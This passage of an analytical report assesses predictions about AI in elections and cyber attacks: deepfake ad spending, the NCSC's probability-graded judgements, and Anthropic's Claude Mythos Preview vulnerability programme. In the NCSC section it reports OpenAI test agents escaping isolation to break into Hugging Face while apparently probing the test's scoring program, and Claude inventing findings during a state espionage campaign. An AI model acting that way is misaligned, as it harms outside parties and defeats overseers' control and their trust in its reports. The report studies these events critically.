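Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University who tracks political deepfakes, told Tuquero that bans, detection and public awareness had all mattered. Nobody repeated the Biden robocall on a similar scale after the FCC acted, which fits his view. But the FCC already had rules against deceptive robocalls, and a voice impersonator could have made the same recording, so it is hard to say what the new ruling added.

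India and Bangladesh offer a partial comparison, since neither had a specific law against election deepfakes. An Indian fact-checking organisation reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. This supports the view that older methods of deception were good enough. It doesn't show that precautions were useless, because the American companies' filters also applied to users in South Asia, much as repaired software protected countries that had spent little on Y2K.

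People also feared legal action where there was no deepfake law. An Indian artist who works with AI told Michigan Public that he made obvious memes because candidates could sue him for defamation over anything more realistic, and that everyone in his trade was "afraid of legal notices". American campaigns seem to have worried more about embarrassment. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025), a study of how US campaigns used generative AI, found that campaigns held back because they expected the media and the public to react badly, according to the summary in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026).

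Poor tools may explain the lack of convincing video, but they can't explain everything, since a recording that cost $1 was good enough to alarm a country. People could also deceive voters without AI. A Russian network hired an actress to claim on camera that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run accident. The rumour about Haitians eating pets spread because Donald Trump and JD Vance repeated it, and the AI images came afterwards.

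The demand explanation fits much of what researchers know about persuasion. *Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight Institute paper on generative AI and elections, argues that mass persuasion is difficult, that campaigns struggle to reach the people they want to influence, and that personal and social circumstances matter more to voters than AI content does. The explanation is weakest for fakes that don't need to change anyone's opinion. A voter who is falsely told that the polling station has moved may stay at home whatever they believe about the candidates. Kapoor and Narayanan also say their argument applies best to polarized, close races in which both sides already reach most voters.

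### From almost no AI ads to $187 million

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for later elections. Something close to the scenario Farid feared happened in Ireland in October 2025. A few days before the presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. The fake didn't change the winner, but her margin was wide enough that it could still have shifted the vote by several points.

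Warnings resumed before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) appeared eleven months before the vote, and The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) appeared one month before it. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen was more careful. He told Tuquero in June that AI content would certainly play a bigger role than in 2024, which proved correct, but that its effect remained to be seen.

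Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes how researchers at Wesleyan University and elsewhere counted the ads. They followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and had trained staff look for AI visuals. Their running totals were:

| Count made or ending in | AI ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
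| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| The last weekend before the vote | nearly 300 | over $187 million |

For the whole 2024 cycle, the researchers had found about $50,000 in spending. Deck (2026) notes in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending therefore rose more than 3,000-fold. The researchers call their totals an undercount because advertisers often don't disclose AI. They may also have searched harder in 2026, but that could hardly explain so large a rise. The $187 million doesn't measure deception, though, because it is the cost of showing the ads, and some of them were obvious satire or used AI only to improve an image.

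The elections then passed without major disruption, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One AI ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed James Talarico, a Democrat running in Texas, defacing a Bible, but both candidates won. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) adds that over 90% of the spending on AI ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

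That headline is overstated. Polls had predicted a Democratic landslide, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Ken Paxton's supporters also ran an AI ad of his primary opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won that primary before losing to Talarico. Neither his primary win nor the November defeats show whether AI ads work. A campaign could test an ad by showing it in a randomly chosen half of a group of similar towns and comparing the results.

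### What the midterms say about the explanations

The surge in AI ads supports the view that campaigns had been holding back. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, the non-profit behind Jackson and Harper's study, told Tuquero that President Trump's use of AI images had made the practice seem normal. Production also became cheaper. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) cites an ad maker's estimate that a scene costs $200,000 to make with AI and $2 million to film. Cheaper and better tools can't fully explain the surge, though, because both parties could buy them, yet pro-Republican sponsors made about 80% of the ads.

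Fear of the new laws seems to have mattered less than fear of a backlash. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) reports that more than 30 states had laws on AI in political advertising by June 2026, yet the use of AI in these ads soared. The laws had gaps. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and there was still no federal law (Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026). Oregon officials were investigating a candidate in a test case of a disclosure law that was already two years old (OPB, 2026).

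The test is less clear for the other precautions because some grew stronger and others weaker. The federal government cut its election-protection teams in 2025, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up election units. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested chatbots between February and October 2026 and found that most couldn't recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, sometimes including their own. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) concludes that the safeguards still had significant flaws.

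The quiet midterms should still shift our view slightly towards limited demand, rather than precautions, as the reason 2024 was quiet. Suppose somebody had thought the two explanations equally likely. They might have given a 40% chance of visible disruption in 2026 if precautions were the reason, and a 10% chance if limited demand was. The first figure is higher because AI use was soaring and federal protection had shrunk. After a quiet election, the probability of the demand explanation rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. It would rise less for somebody who thought that stronger state laws and company units had made up for the federal cuts.

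The midterms barely tested the view that the tools were too poor, because many advertisers chose absurd scenes that nobody would mistake for real. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, predicts in KPBS's report that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell AI ads from others. If he is right and the ads still don't change votes, poor tools will no longer be a plausible explanation for their lack of effect.

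Foreign operations gave some support to the argument about distribution. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles, according to the analysis firm Graphika. But an Iranian operation got real outlets to publish almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. The articles began appearing in July 2025, but OpenAI didn't disclose the operation until October 2026. Most were about US-Iran relations rather than the midterms, but the delay shows how long a successful fake can go uncounted.

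Some researchers think votes were never the main concern. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't capture. People can also dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage for the dishonest that researchers call the *liar's dividend*. In 2024, for instance, Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated a crowd of Harris supporters. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reported this worry two months before the midterms, so it isn't just a retreat after a failed prediction. But trust was falling before generative AI arrived, so anyone who gives this warning needs to say how much further it will fall, and by what measure.

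### Whether 2024 lowered people's guard

The Munich Security Conference's analysts warned that relief about 2024 could lead to complacency. State legislators and voters have shown little sign of it. Legislators kept passing laws, and after the midterms, 61% of Americans in a survey that KPBS cites were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reports that the federal government's cooperation with states and industry against foreign influence weakened before the 2026 midterms. But the quiet elections of 2024 may have contributed little to this change. When Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence in February 2025, she cited other priorities and the risk that prosecutors would abuse their powers.

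Campaigns changed the most. They had expected voters to punish them for using AI, but by 2026 many no longer expected this. The quiet of the 2024 elections may have encouraged them, but so may Trump's example and the lower cost of AI, and all three came at about the same time.

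## The UK's assessments of AI and cyber attacks, 2024 and 2025

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has assessed how AI would change cyber attacks. Unlike most people who warned about deepfakes, it often gave both a probability and a deadline. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Both give words such as "unlikely" a fixed meaning, so we can compare some of their judgements with what happened. Other judgements are worded so loosely that nothing could contradict them.

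### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts share a *probability yardstick*, which ties seven phrases to ranges of probability. UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets them out:

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
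| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use phrases because an exact figure such as 55% would suggest more precision than most intelligence allows. Readers who haven't seen the table may still be surprised by what the phrases mean. An analyst who calls an event "unlikely" expects about three in ten such events to happen, and a "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than a coin landing heads.

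Analysts can also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, according to how sound and stable the basis for a judgement is. The NCSC didn't publish these ratings in either assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether a judgement of "unlikely" rests on good intelligence or an educated guess.

According to the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), a judgement should be falsifiable and contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The table shows how well five of the NCSC's judgements and one of its assumptions meet a similar standard. The first four rows are from 2024 and the last two are from 2025.

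| Claim | Probability | Clarity | Condition | Deadline | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will raise the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Poor: no measure of AI's share | No AI breakthrough | January 2026 | Plausible, but not shown |
| AI will contribute to the ransomware threat | Likely | Poor: any contribution counts | No AI breakthrough | January 2026 | Plausible, but not shown |
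| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI | Unlikely | Fair: examples but no definition | No AI breakthrough | End of 2024 | No public case |
| No significant breakthrough in transformative AI | None (an assumption) | Fair: defined, but very broadly | Not applicable | January 2026 | Held as worded |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Fair: "advanced" undefined | None | 2027, start or end unclear | Happened, on a literal reading |
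| Critical systems will become more vulnerable | Realistic possibility | Poor: no baseline | Defences lag or don't change | 2027 | Unresolved |

### Whether AI increased attacks

The NCSC counts the attacks that organisations report to it, the incidents it helps with, and those serious enough to be "nationally significant". The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* give the totals for the years since the first assessment.

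| Year to August | Reports | Incidents needing NCSC help | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Judging by the last column alone, a reader would have concluded in 2025 that the NCSC was right, but might have concluded a year later that it was wrong. The other columns don't show a steady rise. Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks* reports that 43% of businesses in the government's survey had a breach or attack in 2025–26, down from 50% two years earlier. But the proportion that lost revenue or share value because of one rose from 2% to 5% in the latest year, so attacks may have become rarer but more damaging.

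A rise or fall in the number of attacks doesn't test the NCSC's judgement that AI would increase them, because the judgement compares the real world with an unobserved one in which attackers had no AI. Suppose there would have been 100 attacks without AI, AI adds 20%, and better policing prevents a quarter of the total. The count falls to 100 × 1.2 × 0.75 = 90, even though the judgement is true. If AI adds nothing but a flaw in popular software leads to 50 extra attacks, the count rises to 150, even though the judgement is false.

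The NCSC made this mistake itself at the end of its 2024 assessment, where it wrote that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks "will indicate" that attackers had used AI effectively. Such an increase could have many other causes. Expert Insights' *UK Sees A 50% YoY Increase In Significant Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) links at least 29 of the NCSC's cases that year to known software flaws. (The 50% in the title is the rise in the most serious incidents the NCSC handled, from 12 to 18. Nationally significant incidents more than doubled.) Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* attributes many of the 2025 incidents to states or highly capable criminals, who were dangerous before they had AI. The NCSC's staff also decide which incidents count as nationally significant, so stricter or looser grading would change the total.

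Looking at how attackers used AI in individual cases is more informative than counting attacks. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, reports in *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) that none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. This supports a less quoted judgement in the 2025 assessment, that AI would "highly likely" increase attacks by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones.

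The ransomware judgement has the same weakness, to a greater degree. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The NCSC wrote that AI would "likely contribute" to it, which would be true if even one gang used a chatbot to write better emails. The share of businesses hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1% in the latest survey, but AI may have kept it from falling further.

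Mitigation also affected these figures, because it stopped some attacks that would otherwise have entered the statistics. The NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, published with the first assessment, urged organisations to protect themselves. A month later, the National Crime Agency and foreign police forces took over the systems of LockBit, then the leading ransomware group. In the year to August 2024, the NCSC sent 542 individual warnings to organisations with signs of an attack, up from 258. Almost half concerned early signs of ransomware, so the victims could remove the intruders before they locked anything. There is no evidence that the assessment caused the takeover or the warnings, and police had been pursuing LockBit long before it was published.

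### Advanced uses and the missing breakthrough

The judgement that more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely to be realised before 2025" has a clearer deadline. The NCSC gave some indication of what these uses were, including malware generated by a model that a state had trained for the purpose. Nobody has publicly documented such a case from before the deadline. If we read "unlikely" as 30% and assume no such case occurred, the judgement's Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09. However, a secret success by a foreign intelligence service would leave no public trace, so the absence of reported cases is weaker evidence here than it would be for a flood.

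In all its 2024 judgements, the NCSC assumed there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI". It defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks). Few people would say such a system had arrived by January 2026, so the assumption held and the judgements can be graded.

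The assumption was still a poor choice for an assessment of cyber attacks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and other companies soon built similar models that were much better at programming. Such models could help an attacker a great deal without transforming society. It would have been more useful for the NCSC to name a level of skill at cyber tasks and say which judgements it would change if AI reached that level.

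In 2025, the NCSC dropped the assumption and wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which means a probability of 55% to 75% on the yardstick. Its later judgements therefore allow for surprises, so if one proves wrong, fast progress in AI is not an excuse.

In 2024 the NCSC also published a table of how much AI would help different attackers by early 2026, on a scale from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift". The scale has no numbers, and "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift", which few readers would guess. One entry looks too low. The NCSC expected AI to give highly capable states minimal help in moving through a network after breaking in. In September 2025, within the forecast period, Anthropic detected a campaign in which AI did most of the work at that stage and others. However, using AI for work that skilled attackers could have done themselves does not necessarily make them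 more successful.

### Three cases against one judgement

In May 2025, the NCSC wrote that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks was "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would still need to be involved. Three later cases test this judgement.

Anthropic published its report on the espionage campaign in November 2025. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Outside security researchers complained that the company had released too little detail for them to check its account.

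The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, measured how far models could get on their own in a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. AISI had given the model access to the network and told it to attack, and nobody was defending the network. AISI said the result couldn't show whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

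The third case was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without further instructions. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but roughly 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

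| | Fully automated | End to end | Real target | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | No | Yes, with people's help | Yes | Probably |
| AISI's simulation | Yes, once started | Yes, in 3 of 10 attempts | No | Doubtful without defenders |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Only the Hugging Face break-in meets the NCSC's wording. The espionage campaign doesn't, because people still made the important decisions, and it fits the NCSC's expectation that attackers would combine human skill with automation. AISI showed that a model could carry out every step, but in a laboratory run rather than an attack, so its result would count only if "development" meant that somebody had built the ability, whether or not they used it.

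The break-in counts against the NCSC's judgement that skilled people would need to remain in the loop, because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company without anybody in the loop. The claim was about what the technology required, and the NCSC didn't limit the sentence to hostile groups. A reasonable objection is that the NCSC was writing about hostile states and criminals, and OpenAI's agents were neither. If the judgement is read as applying only to those groups, it still stands, because no criminal had access to 1,200 of OpenAI's newest agents and the case doesn't show that attackers could have done the same.

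"Advanced" is also open to dispute because the NCSC never defined it. A break-in that came from a supposedly sealed test, and that the test's operator took a week to trace, is hard to call basic. Wording such as "a state or criminal group breaks into an organisation, with no human decisions after launch, by 31 December 2027" would have settled most of this in advance. It would also have set a clear deadline, because "to 2027" could mean the beginning or end of the year.

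### Why one event doesn't refute an "unlikely"

If we count the break-in, an event that the NCSC had given a 25% to 35% chance happened. About three in ten of the events it rates "unlikely" should happen if its ratings are well calibrated. If none ever did, the rating would overstate their probability.

The break-in counts somewhat against the rating. A 30% forecast gets a Brier score of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, where lower is better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If a rival analyst had put the chance at 70%, and we had thought the two equally likely to be right, the probability that the rival was right would rise after the break-in to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 70%, which is a reason to listen to the rival but not to dismiss the NCSC.

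A failed "almost certain" judgement is much more damaging. If the NCSC had said 97%, the rival had said 70% and the event hadn't happened, the probability in favour of the rival would rise to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.03) = 91%. The NCSC used "almost certain" or "almost certainly" nine times in the 2024 assessment, and "unlikely" once. But several of the "almost certain" judgements, such as the one about the volume of attacks, are worded so that they can hardly fail, so they provide little evidence of the NCSC's accuracy.

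### If defences lag

The judgement about critical systems, such as power stations and hospitals, is the only one of the six that depends on how people respond. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that these systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". In this report's terms, that judgement is a projection, while the one about automated attacks is a forecast.

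The condition seems to have been at least partly met. Jarnecki (2025), of the defence think tank RUSI, wrote that the threat was growing faster than defences. The NCSC's 2026 review gives the same view, according to techUK. Defences still improved. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that certificates under Cyber Essentials, a government scheme for basic security, rose by almost 20% in a year, and enrolment in the NCSC's early-warning service rose by 52%. In October 2026, the government announced £60 million for a national automated defence system and £70 million for a centre to track vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

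"No change" is clearly false, so the judgement depends on "lag". If defences fall behind what attackers can do, systems become more vulnerable almost by definition, so a probability of 40% to 50% looks too low. The NCSC may have meant that defences would improve late but still catch up by 2027, or that "more vulnerable" required a large change, but it didn't say so.

The NCSC also left out half of the estimate, the probability if defences kept pace, so a minister couldn't tell how much risk better defences would remove. The hydrologists, by contrast, gave their council figures for both the old dike and the new one.

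The National Cyber Security Centre also did not say how to measure vulnerability. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in June 2026 that it had handled over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in a year. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that about 75% of them were believed to be linked to states. But the number of incidents depends on how hard attackers try as well as how weak the systems are. The share of systems that run on outdated technology would be a better baseline. In January 2026 the government estimated that about 28% of its own technology was outdated, and it could publish this figure every year.

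Before Horne spoke, Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview had led ministers to write to businesses in April and the NCSC to warn of a coming "patch wave". His new judgement was firmer than the one from 2025. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as saying it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known weaknesses in critical infrastructure's old technology. The new judgement is also easier to check, because one well-documented attack would confirm it and it doesn't depend on what defenders do.

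The yardstick helps only if people who repeat a judgement keep its wording. RUSI's summary of the same speech changed "highly likely" to "likely", which lowered the probability from at least 80% to at most 75%. It also added that the attacks would be "at scale", so fewer outcomes would fulfil the prediction. In November, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI-powered malicious software would feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. TechUK's summary also reduced this to "likely".

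### Grading analysts on many forecasts

Checking whether analysts' probabilities are accurate requires comparing many of them with what happened. Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, using 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts had assigned numerical probabilities to their judgements, so the researchers didn't have to guess what "likely" meant.

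They found that calibration and *discrimination* were both very good. Discrimination is how well forecasters separate events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster who gives every event its long-run average probability can be well calibrated but has no discrimination. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and everybody did better on easier questions.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they thought probable happened more often than they said, and events they thought improbable happened less often. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the error. They made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't avoiding a judgement by staying near 50%.

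This is better than the experts did in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In that long study, academics and commentators were often overconfident and did only slightly better than chance. They did not beat crude rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, and did clearly worse than formal statistical models. Mandel and Barnes suggest that intelligence analysts are more cautious because they must answer to sceptical readers for their mistakes. That is plausible, but the two groups also answered different questions.

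The Canadian result doesn't transfer easily to the NCSC. Barnes had managed the unit that wrote the reports, although that doesn't make the scores wrong. The unit mostly forecast politics in the Middle East and Africa, where there is a long history to learn from. Its reports were for Canadian officials and seldom changed what foreign governments did, so they would rarely make their own forecasts wrong. A public warning about AI and cyber attacks has no such history to draw on, and it can lead people to prevent the attacks it forecasts.

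Published phrases are also harder to score than numbers. In the United States, Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked analysts to read intelligence reports and infer the probabilities behind them. A prediction market, in which analysts traded on the same questions, was more accurate than the inferred probabilities. Mandel replied in 2019 that the readers might have misunderstood the reports, in which case the study partly measured how well they understood them. The British yardstick reduces this problem, but "unlikely" could still mean 25% or 35%.

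The UK doesn't appear to publish anything comparable to the Canadian study. Its analytical standards require analysts to keep fully referenced copies of their reports and to explain how a new judgement differs from earlier ones, but they don't mention scoring old judgements. The NCSC said its 2025 assessment built on the 2024 one, but it didn't check which of the earlier judgements had proved correct. The government has run an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, since 2020, but has not released a full record of its accuracy.

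Twenty separate "unlikely" judgements with clear outcomes would usually be enough to show whether the NCSC was well calibrated or underconfident. If the true chance of each event was 30%, about six should have happened. If the NCSC's analysts were as cautious as the Canadians and the true chance was only 10%, about two should have. Treating four or more events as a sign of good calibration, and three or fewer as a sign of underconfidence, would give the right answer almost nine times in ten. The two public assessments contain only two such judgements, and the outcome of one is still in dispute.

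## Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview

The NCSC's two assessments covered AI in general, but on 7 April 2026 Anthropic warned about a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had built the model and was selling it, though it had decided not to release it to the public. It also started a large programme to prevent the harm it described. If no wave of attacks followed, that alone would not show whether the programme had worked or the warning had been a false alarm.

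### The announcement and Project Glasswing

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working way of using it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, said that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, and warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

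The same day, the company's researchers published technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They used a simple procedure, giving the model a program's source code on an isolated system, asking it to find a vulnerability and letting it run experiments. Another copy of the model then checked whether each bug report was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

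The researchers also tested whether models could write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

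Carlini and colleagues expected a "tumultuous" transition followed by a long-run advantage for defenders, but they gave no probability for the harm and no date for the end of the transition. Either a bad year, during the transition, or a quiet year, after it, would therefore fit their forecast.

### The British response

Ministers wrote an open letter to businesses in April, and the NCSC warned of a coming "patch wave", a surge of security updates that organisations would have to install. The government had its own evidence of what the model could do, because AISI had tested it that month and watched it complete a simulated attack. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, called the model a "warning shot" but not yet a national security threat. These descriptions are compatible, because a model can be very capable while hardly any attacker has access to one like it.

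Defenders who take the patch-wave warning seriously help make it come true, because they look for flaws to fix, and each fix is another update to install.

The warning is also easy to check. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, reports that 45% more vulnerabilities were newly published in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. VulnCheck could link only 126 of the vulnerabilities published in that half to Anthropic's own findings. Glasswing partners and people using other AI tools probably found many more, but half of the period came before the announcement.

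### Three claims in one warning

The warning contained at least three claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly. Press coverage and critics often treated it as a single claim to believe or reject.

| Claim | Independent support by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model can find and exploit serious flaws | Strong, though older models can find some of the same flaws |
| Attackers will use models like it | Some attackers use AI agents, but there is little evidence about models this capable |
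| The harm could be severe | No direct test |

Besides AISI's test, the best support for the first claim comes from organisations that used the model on their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla had no obvious reason to invent flaws in its own browser.

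It is much less clear whether only Mythos Preview could have found such flaws. The security blog flyingpenguin (2026) reports that the researcher Niels Provos reproduced one of Anthropic's findings with older Claude models and with GLM 5.1, a model that anyone can download. Another tester produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75, and two of them matched flaws Anthropic had showcased.

These results weaken the claim that the model was unique, but they concern finding flaws rather than exploiting them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) names the model's skill at exploitation as one of the main reasons for restricting it. Searching is also cheaper when you already know where to look. The single run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic had to pay for all thousand runs because it couldn't know which one would succeed.

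If older public models can find serious flaws, defenders have less reason to pay for Mythos Preview, but they may have just as much to worry about, because attackers can use the older models too.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic also scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain, and published running totals on a dashboard. The May figures come from the update and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). Both columns include some findings by other Claude models.

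| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The model found flaws much faster than people could deal with them. Of the 5,087 findings reported by November, outside security firms had checked only 1,862. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without that check, and some of those may not be real flaws. Maintainers then had to write and release the fixes, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A patch protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic notes that its count doesn't show how many have.

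Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported an even lower figure of 217 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) had counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. Anthropic's own dashboard shows almost three times as many. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had found a similar gap, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard.

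Both counts leave out most of the work Glasswing's partners did on their own software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that these figures came from only 33 organisations, and that developers had released over 9,300 patches, including those for Anthropic's own findings. That is only about 7% of the total, but far more than 217. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. That estimate is unreliable if the partners who answered its survey had found the most.

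There is little evidence on how long patches take. In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then had been patched. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slowest cases, which were still unpatched. The November dashboard gives no updated average.

An early estimate of severity also proved too high. In April, human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and Carlini and colleagues calculated how many serious flaws there would be if that rate held. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for only 62%. Garrity later found that maintainers rated severity even lower. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers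 rated 51.3% that way.

Anthropic's 90-day deadline fell on 6 July. The May update met it in that it gave early lessons and counts of fixes, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a fuller review in July. VulnCheck complained that month that Anthropic hadn't updated the ledger since launching it, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadlines.

### What attackers did

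By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck took this as a sign that the danger had been overstated. That doesn't follow, because Glasswing is supposed to get flaws fixed before attackers use them. The warning also covered flaws that attackers would find with their own models, and nobody would credit those to Anthropic.

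VulnCheck's wider figures are more useful. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities with new evidence of exploitation rose by 10%, while the number published rose far more. About 200 were exploited within a month of publication, a similar number to earlier years. But the typical delay between publication and evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. These figures are not a strong test of Anthropic's warning, because they end in June, when few people outside Glasswing had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

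Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, found that most of attackers' AI use in the first half of the year added to existing techniques. HaystackID describes attacks in late May in which an AI agent worked inside systems after a break-in. These attacks show that attackers use agents, but not that they needed one as capable as Mythos Preview. VulnCheck's data can't show this either, because they record who discovered a flaw, not which model an attacker used.

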